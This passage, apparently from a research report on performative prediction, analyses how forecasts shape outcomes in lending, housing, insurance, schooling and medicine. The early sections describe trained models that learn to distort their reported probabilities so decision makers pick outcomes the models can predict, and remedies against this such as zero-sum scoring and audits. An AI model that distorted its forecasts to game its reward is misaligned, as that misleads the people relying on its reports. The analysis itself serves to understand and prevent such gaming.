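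In this example, randomising costs the lender only about 0.07 per 100 lent. But the outcomes with the greatest weight are the rarest, so the score is noisy. The lender must also be willing to charge every price on the schedule to someone, including prices it expects to regret. Hudson doubts that people can commit to an action if they think it is bad enough.

Some methods don't require the decision itself to be random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has several people report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. None of them can be sure what the lender will decide, and this uncertainty replaces randomisation. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores experts on an observable proxy for each action's consequences, so their scores don't depend on the decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats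 such methods as interchangeable ways to supply a scoring outcome that the advice hasn't distorted. For a lender, the difficulty is finding a proxy that is as informative about an untried interest rate as real repayments would be.

### Scoring only the gap

Since the unpredictability term creates the incentive to steer, another remedy is to remove it from the score. Stating 0% would then bring a penalty of 0.0036 and stating 11.4% a penalty of zero. The squared gap depends on the true probability, which nobody knows, but a group of similar borrowers provides an estimate. If n borrowers receive the same forecast p at the same rate, and a share d of them default, Boeken and colleagues use

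(d − p)² − d(1 − d)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the difference that chance alone would produce. For 100 borrowers with a stated risk of 0% and six defaults, the estimate is 0.0030. It can be negative when the observed share is very close to the forecast, but on average it equals the true squared gap. Two borrowers at each rate are enough for honest forecasts to score best on average, though with so few the score would be extremely noisy.

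This method works for a single number as well as for a schedule, if a correct forecast exists. Every self-consistent forecast has a gap of zero, so the method doesn't favor a forecast of certain default over one of 11.4%, or the reverse.

The correction for chance assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession they don't. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is 0.05, the score still contains 5% of the unpredictability term. The best-scoring report for the loan then falls to 7.4%, and 9.4% of borrowers default when that is the report. A lender could reduce this problem by pooling loans from many years and regions.

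### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson cancels the steering incentive by making two or more models compete. With two models, each receives its own score minus the other's:

score of model 1 = S(p₁, y) − S(p₂, y).

Steering the lender towards more predictable borrowers raises both models' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage. Each model's only remaining incentive is to be more accurate than its rival at whatever rate the lender charges.

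The lender also needs a rule for when the models disagree. In one version, it judges each rate by whichever forecast makes that rate look best. Suppose one model exaggerates the risk at a 30% rate and the other reports it honestly. The lender uses the honest figure and charges 30%, and the exaggerating model loses. If a model instead understates the risk to make a bad rate look attractive, its rival can profit by reporting that risk honestly. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the lender takes its best option and each model reports honestly about that option. Models may still misstate the risk at rates the lender doesn't charge, but a large enough misstatement gives the rival a chance to profit. If the lender chooses at random among the rates it finds acceptable, the models must be honest about all of them, and the lender never has to try a terrible rate.

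Hudson's proof concerns schedules, but the same kind of score also works for a single forecast, as in the invented loan example. Suppose the lender sets its rate from the average of two models' forecasts. If one forecast is 11.4% and the other is 0%, the average is 5.7%, and 8.5% of borrowers default. The 0% forecast is much further from the actual default rate, so the model that gave it loses. As long as the sensitivity stays below 1, neither model can gain by moving away from 11.4% while the other stays there.

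Hudson trained models with the steering term included, in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but much worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving, and training on that score also reduced steering that a model had already learned. Each model competed against a copy whose answers stayed fixed during the update. This matters because two copies that always gave the same answer would score zero whatever they stated.

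The proof assumes that the competing models have the same information. Chen and colleagues show what can happen when they don't. A company will invest in solar or wind power, and an expert earns money for improving on the previous forecast, which gave wind a 40% chance of making a profit and solar a two in three chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one in three. An honest report leads the company to choose wind and earns the expert nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert is paid for correcting the solar forecast. A lender's model could similarly skew its forecasts to steer the lender toward interest rates at which it has better information than its rival.

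Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can guarantee this result whatever the decision maker wants. A developer is therefore unlikely to choose the right incentive by accident.

### Adding audits to the reward

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, keeps the proper score but adds a fine for misreporting. The expected fine grows with the distance between the stated probability and the honest one. In one of Chan's models, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves halfway, the honest forecast is 30% and the expected fine is c times the squared distance, the best report under the Brier score is

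0.30 − 0.10/c.

The forecaster reports 20% with a fine of c = 1 and 29% with c = 10. However large c is, the report stays below 30%, because a tiny distortion incurs almost no penalty and still brings a small gain from steering.

Chan proposes giving the forecaster a flat payment and fining misreports, instead of paying for accuracy. The forecaster then gains nothing from steering, and any positive fine makes honest reporting its best strategy. This looks like a good arrangement for a human expert, who can be paid a salary and investigated. Chan leaves open how to fine an algorithm. In training, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, so the harder problem is finding an auditor who can recognise a misreport. If the auditor measures the gap from groups of real loans, a flat payment minus the fine amounts to the gap score of Boeken and colleagues.

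### Choosing a reward for a lender that quotes one price

A consumer lender that needs a single number for each applicant can hold the outcome fixed during training or score only the gap. Both methods give 11.4% for the invented loan, and neither requires the lender to hide forecasts or randomise rates. They suit a consumer lender because it makes many similar loans. A bank that lends to a few dozen large companies may never have two borrowers with the same forecast and rate, so it can't estimate the gap this way. Competing models would suit the bank better because they can be scored one loan at a time, but only if they are all given the same files.

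A lender that quotes each applicant one price can still quote different prices to similar applicants. Suppose it charges 18.5% to nine in ten of them and randomly assigns the rest to 15% or 22%, half to each. The losses at 15% almost cancel the profits at 22%, so the experiment costs about 0.006 per 100 lent. The lender can then train a model on the schedule and use its pricing software to find the break-even rate. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one round of fitting gives the correct schedule if separation holds and every rate on the schedule has some chance of being charged. Retraining on a single number would take several years of loans to settle.

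The lender would probably need several years of data, or a wider spread of rates, to measure borrowers' sensitivity well. With 10,000 loans a year, 500 borrowers would pay 15% and 500 would pay 22%. The two groups' true default rates differ by 2.8 percentage points, but chance typically moves the measured difference by about two points in either direction. Even with enough data, the experiment would give the model no incentive to report honestly about a rate of 5% or 50%.

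## Experiments that randomise prices or announce forecasts

Several lenders have offered real borrowers randomised interest rates, usually to find out how much they could charge. These trials give a rough idea of how much a stated risk of default changes the actual risk when it is used to set the interest rate.

### From a measured effect to a sensitivity

The trials randomised interest rates and not forecasts, so they measure only one link in the chain. The sensitivity is the product of two effects:

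f′(p) = extra default per point of interest × extra interest per point of stated risk.

The second effect, of stated risk on interest, comes from the lender's pricing rule. If the lender aims to break even and its costs are a share c of the loan, the effect is (1 + c)/(1 − p)², where p is the stated risk. In the invented loan, each point of interest adds 0.4 points of default, and at a stated risk of 11.4% each point of stated risk adds 1.34 points of interest. Multiplying these gives the earlier figure of 0.54 points of default per point of stated risk. If a lender charges everyone the same rate, its forecasts don't affect default through the price, however strongly borrowers react to interest.

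The first effect can combine moral hazard with selection. A lender forecasting losses among the people who accept its offer needs their combined effect. Once a borrower has accepted, only moral hazard matters, because a new rate can't change who took the loan.

### Separating selection from moral hazard

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) measured the two effects separately with a South African company that made small loans, mostly for four months, at about 200% a year. The company mailed offers to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, each at a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. The company's software revealed the rate a client would actually pay only after the client had applied, been approved and chosen a loan. In 41% of cases, this rate was lower than the one in the letter.

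If two groups of clients both pay 7% a month, but one answered a letter offering 7% and the other a letter offering 11%, any difference in repayment comes from selection, because their loan terms are the same. If both groups answered the 11% letter but only one then got 7%, any difference in repayment comes from moral hazard, because the same offer attracted both.

About 12% of the loans ended up in collection, usually after at least three months of missed payments. Raising the monthly rate in the letter by one percentage point increased that share by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, and raising the rate actually charged by the same amount increased it by 0.1. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so either effect could be zero. A weak selection effect is also hard to interpret, because a high offer might attract both riskier people and people who plan to work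 harder at repaying.

A third randomisation gave a clearer result. After clients had completed the paperwork, the company told 47% of them that they would keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time. Depending on the measure, these clients defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average. The promise didn't change what they owed on the current loan, so lighter payments can't explain the difference. A high stated risk could therefore cause defaults by removing the prospect of cheap credit later, even if the current rate stays the same.

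Together, the two interest-rate estimates imply that each extra percentage point of monthly interest raised default by 0.8 points. If the company charged interest on the original sum throughout, that extra point added four points to the total price of a four-month loan, so each point of price raised default by about 0.2 points. At the rates in the trial, break-even pricing would add roughly 1.5 points of price per point of stated risk, so each point of stated risk would raise default by about 0.3 points, a sensitivity of about 0.3. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true sensitivity could be zero or twice as high.

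In practice, the company set interest rates in bands, from 7.75% a month for its safest clients to 11.75% for its riskiest. By the same estimates, wrongly moving a client from the lowest band to the highest would raise the chance that the loan goes to collection by about three percentage points.

### Online loans in China

In early 2018 a large Chinese online lender randomly divided 11,180 approved applicants into two groups. It offered one group its usual price, which averaged 36% of the sum borrowed over a year, and the other group 21.5%. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) analyses the results. At the higher price 58% of applicants took the loan, compared with 65% at the lower price. The lender lost about 13% of promised payments at the higher price and 11% at the lower.

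Ten extra points of interest therefore added about one point of losses. The borrowers paid the rate they were offered, so the trial can't separate selection from moral hazard. But a lender setting rates needs the combined effect anyway.

DeFusco and colleagues use the same break-even rule as the invented loan, with costs of 14.35% of the sum lent. When losses are around 12%, the rule adds about 1.5 percentage points of interest for each point of stated losses, so the sensitivity is about 0.15. They calculate that the lender would break even at an interest rate of 30.4% once borrowers had reacted. At that rate the lender loses about 12% of promised payments, so 12% is the self-consistent forecast.

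The real lender's scores could not have had this effect, because the lender quoted every applicant the same total price and used the score to determine how much they could borrow.

### Credit cards in Britain and Mexico

A British credit card company that served people with poor credit histories ran a trial on customers who already owed it money. *Subprime Consumer Credit Demand* (Alan and Loranth, 2013) studied 39,883 of them. In February 2008, the company raised the interest rate by five percentage points for most of these customers and left it unchanged for 2,575. Over the next four months, 3.6% of the customers on the old rate were continuously behind on their payments. The increase raised that share by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5.

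The company earned about 8% more interest and saw no clear rise in missed payments. But four months is a short time, and the company wrote off debts only after six. The higher rate added only about £6 to three months of interest. Even over this short time, the data are compatible with a rise in missed payments of 1.4 percentage points, or 0.28 per point of interest, which is nearly three times the Chinese estimate.

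*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger and longer trial in Mexico, with 144,000 holders of a credit card aimed at people with little or no credit history. The bank randomly set their annual interest rates at 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and their minimum monthly payments at 5% or 10% of the debt, and kept those terms for 26 months. About 19% of those with the 45% rate and the 5% minimum payment defaulted. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points.

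Experts expected a much larger effect. Mexican regulators predicted an average fall of 8.6 points for the first 18 months and respondents on a forecasting platform predicted 5, but the actual fall was 1.03. A forecaster that used expert opinion to estimate borrowers' reactions would have overstated its own influence several times.

The fall of 2.5 points is about 0.08 points of default per point of interest. If defaulters repay nothing, one more point of losses over 26 months requires roughly one more point on the annual rate, so the sensitivity is also about 0.08. This figure leaves out selection because all the participants already had the card.

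| Trial | Borrowers | Period | Extra default per point of interest | Rough sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlan and Zinman | South African former clients | Mostly 4-month loans | 0.2, very uncertain | 0.3 |
| DeFusco and colleagues | Chinese online applicants | 12-month loans | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Castellanos and colleagues | Mexican cardholders | 26 months | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Alan and Loranth | British cardholders | 4 months | 0.08, could be zero | Period too short |

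All the sensitivities are well below 1, so retraining would probably settle in these markets. They are also well below the invented loan's 0.54. Suppose the invented borrowers reacted about as strongly as the Chinese ones, with defaults rising 0.1 points for each point of interest, and 6% of them defaulted at a 5% rate. A lender that stated a 6% default probability would charge 11.7% interest, and 6.7% would default. The self-consistent forecast would be 6.8% instead of 11.4%. Ignoring the feedback would still lose the lender money, but the forecast would be wrong by less than one point.

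### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises because economists often report these effects as elasticities, the percentage change in default when the interest rate changes by 1%. Castellanos and colleagues calculate 0.20 for their trial and quote 1.8 for a countrywide Mexican experiment with the microlender Compartamos, which Karlan and Zinman describe in *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*. The second elasticity is nine times the first, but fewer than 1% of Compartamos borrowers defaulted, so cutting their interest rate by a tenth would prevent fewer than 0.2 defaults per 100 borrowers. Castellanos and colleagues also put the Chinese elasticity at 0.01, although the figures DeFusco and colleagues report give about 0.3.

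A default elasticity of 2.2, estimated from an American lender's car loans to risky borrowers, is harder to dismiss. If 15% of borrowers defaulted at a 30% interest rate, that elasticity would mean 1.1 more points of default for each extra point of interest, enough to push the sensitivity above 1. The estimate doesn't come from a randomised trial, so it may partly reflect other differences between borrowers who paid different rates. Still, a few trials are not enough to conclude that feedback is weak in every market.

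The effect of interest rates also varies with borrowers' risk, though not in a consistent direction. In China, ten extra points of interest added 1.2 to 1.3 points of losses among applicants with low credit scores, and about half as much among those with the best scores. In Mexico, the riskiest group was people who had held the card for less than a year. Their default rate was 36%, and the 30-point cut had no measurable effect on them.

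Castellanos and colleagues suggest that new cardholders value the card more because they have fewer other sources of credit, so they try to keep it whatever it costs. The contrast may also arise because the Chinese figure includes selection. High rates may have attracted the riskiest of the low-scoring applicants, while the Mexican trial began after everyone had chosen the card. Either way, a lender that applied one average sensitivity to all customers would correct some forecasts too much and others too little.

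The amount of money involved explains default better than the interest rate does. Using employment records, Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, seven times the effect of the rate change over the same period. But job loss and the changes in card terms had similar effects per peso, with each 1,000 pesos taken from a borrower's cash flow raising default by 0.36 to 0.51 points. A change in the rate therefore matters most to people with large debts, and in Mexico the fall in default was concentrated among those who had used most of their credit limit.

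Dobbie and Skiba (2013), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, compared American payday borrowers just above and just below cut-offs that determined how much they could borrow. They found that borrowing $50 more reduced the probability of default by 17% to 33%. This was not a randomised trial, but people close to a cut-off should be similar. A lender that cuts a loan because it forecasts a high risk of default could therefore make default more likely.

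Longer follow-up also changes the estimates. In Mexico the effect of the rate cut more than doubled between month 18 and month 26. After the trial, the bank put everyone back on a rate of about 55%. The group that had paid 15% still had fewer defaults for nearly three years, probably because they had built up less debt.

Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the trial, when it left borrowers with less cash. Years after the terms had returned to normal, default was about one point lower in the group that had faced the higher minimum, although that estimate is less certain. A lender that retrained its model after two years would have concluded that higher minimum payments cause defaults, and missed the later benefit.

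### Warnings about credit records

Information can change repayment even when the price stays the same. Liao, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, ran two experiments in April 2017 with Quant Group, a Chinese online lending platform. Only some of the platform's lenders reported repayments and defaults to the central bank's credit registry, and their contracts were worded so similarly that new borrowers could hardly tell whether their own lender did. The experiments used loans from one lender that did report, so the warnings to borrowers about reporting were true.

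In the first experiment, 1,464 people had already taken a loan when they received a text message confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, the message included a warning that the registry would receive their repayment record. Of those warned, 5.1% defaulted, compared with 11.4% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Liao and colleagues estimated that the warning reduced defaults by 5.9 percentage points.

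The second experiment gave the warning earlier, to 1,189 of 2,631 people who had been approved for loans but had not yet accepted them. The warning raised acceptance by 3.3 points after adjustment, even though it could have deterred people who expected to default. A possible reason is that a good record would help borrowers get cheaper credit elsewhere. Default among those who took the loan fell by 3.7 points.

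An early warning can affect both who accepts and how they behave, while a late one can affect only behaviour, so the difference between the two results measures selection. Liao and colleagues conclude that selection had no measurable effect. But the first experiment's warned group had only about 17 defaults, and the 2.2-point gap between the two results has a margin of error of about four points either way, so selection could have had a large effect in either direction.

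Adding one sentence to the message reduced default by more than the 30-point rate cut in Mexico did, although the borrowers and loans were very different. A schedule of probabilities would therefore have to state which message the applicant receives as well as the interest rate.

### People who believe an AI has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it, whereas a credit warning tells borrowers about a real consequence. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice.

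Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The participant did not know the prediction, and the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may still take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so find $3 in it.

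In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, larger study, 42% to 45% gave it up for an AI prediction and 15% for a random device. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference. Participants gave up about 43 cents on average, which is 11% of the $4 available when Box B was full and 43% of the $1 available when it was empty.

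No AI had predicted anything, and the participants had heard nothing about its accuracy, but they guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. Those who took both boxes rated its accuracy about as highly as those who gave up the dollar, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choices. Naito and Shirado think that people also differ in whether they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has already predicted.

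The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In a third study, people imagined situations such as a job interview. They chose the option equivalent to taking only Box B in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

The fourth study repeated the game for five rounds and revealed the prediction after each one. For half the participants the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half it always predicted that they would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The increase came from the group predicted to take both boxes, where more people did so as the rounds went on. Ordinary learning could explain the increase, since these participants found Box B empty every time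 they opened it, and the study had no group that played five rounds against a random device.

These results make it plausible that borrowers who know an AI has assessed them will behave differently, but they don't show whether those borrowers would repay more or less. The participants were choosing over a few dollars, and they chose without knowing the prediction. None of the credit trials told borrowers their own predicted chance of default, so the size of that effect is unknown.

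### Effects that random assignment misses

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in default that is too large to be due to chance must come from the rate or the message. The result applies to the people and prices in the trial. The South African company wrote only to former clients with good records, the Mexican bank chose cardholders who had made at least the minimum payment for six months, and the British company left out accounts in default or several months behind. These rules exclude many of the people a model would rate as riskiest.

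The Chinese trial included only people who had already applied, so it can't show how prices affect who applies. It also compared only two prices, so it can't show whether losses rise faster at high rates. If they do, the sensitivity there will be greater than 0.15. The Mexican trial used four rates and found no sign of a curve between 15% and 45%.

A trial at one lender can also give the wrong answer for a whole market. When one lender raises its price, some applicants go to a competitor, and those who stay may be the ones no other lender will accept. Applicants have no cheaper competitor to go to if every lender raises its price because they all use similar models. DeFusco and colleagues argue that their estimate avoids this problem because the trial cut the price below the market rate, so applicants had no better offer elsewhere. That seems reasonable for a price cut, but it doesn't show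 what would happen if one lender raised its price.

The Mexican researchers checked credit records and found no effects on other loans, either in defaults or in new borrowing. But the trial changed the terms of 144,000 of the country's roughly 11 million cards, too few to alter what other banks charged or how much people across the economy could spend. If a widely used model raised rates for millions of people at once, the drop in spending could put some of them out of work. In Mexico, job loss caused far more defaults than the interest rate did.

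## Observation of pricing and allocation systems in use

A trial at one lender can't show what happens when a whole market sees the same estimate. Zillow, the leading American property website, publishes an estimate of the market value of each of 104 million homes, called the Zestimate. It is a forecast of a price rather than a probability, but it can influence its own outcome in the same way. Sellers may consult it when choosing an asking price and buyers when making an offer, and Zillow uses the resulting prices to update its estimates.

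### How far prices follow Zillow's estimate

Homes with higher Zillow estimates sell for more largely because they are better homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) uses three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to isolate the effect of the estimate itself. Each change abruptly moved most estimates by amounts that depended on features such as a home's size, age and type. If prices moved with them, the estimates were probably the cause, because buyers and sellers are unlikely to have revalued the same features at the same moment.

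The researchers recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. A 1% higher Zillow estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% among homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change.

Sale prices responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. This figure comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose prices. It also depends on the details of the method. Using the October change alone gives 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.07, while including estimates recorded up to five days after listing, instead of three, gives 0.18%.

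Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes, each worth 100, and in one week added an average of 20 to the estimates. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The error weakened each time it passed from an estimate to a price, and averaging across comparable homes cancelled errors that affected only some of them.

The simulation probably makes errors fade too fast. It includes the estimate's direct effect on the sale price but not any effect of the asking price. Homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for 0.94% more. In the simulation, an estimate that is 20% too high raises the sale price by about 2%. If the link between asking and sale prices were entirely causal, the increase would be about 16%. Errors would still shrink from one sale to the next, but much more slowly.

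Fu and colleagues used the start of the pandemic as a check against real prices. They compared zip codes where homes already on the market in March 2020 sold unexpectedly well with zip codes where they sold unexpectedly badly. From May to August, asking prices were 4% to 5% higher in the first group. By the end of the year the estimated gap was about 2%, with a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the original gap could have disappeared or lasted.

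### Whether reliance on the estimate grows

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reach a more worrying conclusion. In a simplified version of their model,

sale price = (1 − α)v + αz,

where v is what the home would sell for if nobody saw an estimate, z is the published estimate and α is the market's reliance on it. From Zillow's algorithm changes, they estimate that α is about 15%, so a $10,000 higher estimate raises the sale price by $1,500.

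Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and Zillow publishes an estimate of $440,000. The estimate is $40,000 too high in every row of this table, but Zillow can only compare it with the sale price.

| Reliance | Sale price | Error that Zillow measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 15% | $406,000 | $34,000 |
| 50% | $420,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $440,000 | $0 |

As buyers and sellers rely more on Zillow's estimate, the algorithm looks more accurate than it is, and Zillow publishes a narrower range around the estimate. They then rely on the estimate even more because the range is narrower. In the model's worst case, they rely on it completely, and sale prices are no longer related to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

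In this formula, α is the sensitivity. When α is below 100%, the only self-consistent estimate is the home's underlying value, so feedback makes the algorithm's errors harder to see but doesn't change the right answer. At 100%, any estimate Zillow published would come true.

The papers agree that an error in one home's estimate fades as long as people rely only partly on the estimate. Fu and colleagues treat this reliance as fixed, while Malik and Manzoor let it increase as the algorithm's stated confidence rises. Malik and Manzoor found some evidence for their assumption, since reliance varied with the width of the published range.

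They also point to a June 2021 update. Over the next three months, the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the published range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value. Malik and Manzoor suggest that Zillow was correcting earlier overconfidence, but Zillow may just have changed how it calculates the range. Neither paper measures whether reliance grew over several years, which would decide between the two papers.

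All the remedies Malik and Manzoor consider limit who sees the estimate, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's training method hides some of an AI's answers. A platform that earns money from visitors has little reason to adopt these remedies.

A third model predicts that estimation errors in either direction push prices up. Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, assume that no home sells below its estimate. An overvalued home then sells at its estimate, and the neighbours raise their own expectations. An undervalued home sells for what it is worth, and the algorithm treats the difference as a rise in the value of the location. Errors therefore never cancel out, whereas Fu and colleagues assume they do. But the result depends on a permanent seller's market, and a strict price floor fits poorly with the weak response of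 sale prices that Fu and colleagues measured.

### Discounts for careful driving

In usage-based car insurance, a driver lets the insurer record speed, mileage and hard braking (telematics data) in return for a possible discount. A driver who knows that careful driving will lower the premium may drive more carefully, and a forecast based on past claims would then be too high.

Drivers usually choose whether to be monitored, so comparing monitored drivers with the rest mixes differences in who signs up with changes in how they drive. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 3% chance of making a claim each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and only the safer half sign up. The monitored drivers' claim rate will be two percentage points lower even if monitoring changes nobody's driving. If their rate then falls to 2.5%, only that half-point drop can reflect a change in behaviour.

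Following the same drivers over time controls for lasting differences between the groups, but not for people signing up just when they were about to drive more carefully anyway, for example after having a child. Offering monitoring to a random selection of customers would solve that problem, as random assignment did in the lending trials. Drivers may also return to their old habits when monitoring ends, so an insurer that sets a long-term premium from a few months of monitored driving could underestimate the risk.

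He and Mintz (2026), in *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data*, build both the response to discounts and the return to old habits into a pricing model. They cite a 2019 study by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu in which participants reduced risky behaviour such as hard braking, though that is not the same as making fewer claims. Their own formula for a driver's chance of a claim next year is

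P + θ(p − P) − βcp,

where P is the driver's usual risk, p is this year's risk and c is the discount as a share of the premium. β measures how strongly the driver responds to a discount, and θ measures how much of an earlier change carries over. For example, take a usual risk of 4.3%, a 20% discount, and values of 0.5 for both β and θ. The risk falls to 3.9% after one year and 3.7% after two, and eventually settles at 3.6%. An insurer that kept forecasting 4.3% would be ignoring the effect of its own discount.

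In He and Mintz's simulation, the insurer's annual cost of claims and discounts fell from $12.44 million to an average of $9.48 million, and the average predicted chance of a claim fell from 4.3% to about 3.6%. The 100,000 policies are synthetic, modelled on about 70,000 real Canadian records, and He and Mintz drew the drivers' responses and premiums at random from ranges they chose. When they made the drivers more responsive, the average annual cost fell to $8.57 million. The simulation therefore tests how well the method allocates discounts if drivers respond as assumed, but it provides no evidence that real drivers respond that way.

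### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A warning system for schools should help them prevent the bad outcomes it forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. Each year, the state's education department used more than 40 pieces of information about middle-school pupils and their schools to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It also labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk, and recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

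The labels identified pupils at risk of not graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But these figures can't show whether the warnings helped, since high-risk pupils might have done even worse without them.

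The researchers tested this by comparing pupils whose scores were just below and just above the cut-offs between labels, as Dobbie and Skiba did with payday borrowers. Pupils just below a cut-off received the higher-risk label, so any jump in graduation there should come from that label and whatever help it triggered.

Among 1,888 pupils near the upper cut-off, being labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may well have helped, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

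A small effect would be hard to interpret. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. If the label had no effect, schools may have ignored it, or they may have responded with extra help that didn't work.

The scores also consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help would also raise graduation rates above the scores, but an effect of five or even twelve points can't explain most of a 45-point gap. Non-White pupils who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores of around 60%, so a school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at equal risk.

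Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual scores were needed. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on information about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils that each model rated as most at risk, the graduation rate was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates, about 360 in a year group of 65,000.

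That argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. Choosing by school would also miss struggling pupils in successful schools, although Perdomo and colleagues expect those schools to have more staff time for them. They think the main obstacle in Wisconsin was finding help that worked, because identifying the pupils who needed it was already fairly easy.

### Medical forecasts that stay accurate while doing harm

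In Wisconsin a high-risk label was supposed to attract help, but in medicine a poor prognosis can lead doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer because it has side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive six months, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

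To see why the hospital might not notice, suppose it has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a stated survival chance above 50%.

For comparison, suppose a second hospital predicts heart attacks. Of its 200 patients, 100 have a 30% risk and 100 have a 10% risk. It used to treat nobody and now gives a drug to everyone with a stated risk above 20%. The drug cuts the risk in the 30% group to 12%.

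| | Radiotherapy model | Heart attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes before | 100 deaths | 40 heart attacks |
| Bad outcomes after | 120 deaths | 22 heart attacks |
| Discrimination before | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Discrimination after | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Forecast for the group whose treatment changed | 40% survive | 30% have a heart attack |
| What happens to that group | 20% survive | 12% have a heart attack |

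Discrimination measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome received a higher forecast than one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. Withholding treatment under the first model causes 20 more deaths and widens the gap between the two groups, which improves the model's ranking. The second model prevents 18 heart attacks but then ranks patients barely better than chance. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the helpful one.

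Calibration doesn't distinguish the two models either. Both were calibrated on the old data, and both are now wrong by 18 or 20 points for the group whose treatment changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before use can stay calibrated afterwards only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A forecast that leads doctors to help someone will therefore look wrong when the hospital compares it with the outcome.

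Retraining would make matters worse by preserving the harmful radiotherapy policy and repeatedly interrupting the helpful drug treatment. The retrained radiotherapy model would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. They would still get no treatment and 20% would survive, so the new forecast would be calibrated and self-consistent. The retrained heart attack model would forecast a 12% risk for its high-risk group. That is below the cut-off for the drug, so treatment would stop and start with each retraining, like the nurse visits at the hospital with the 20% cut-off.

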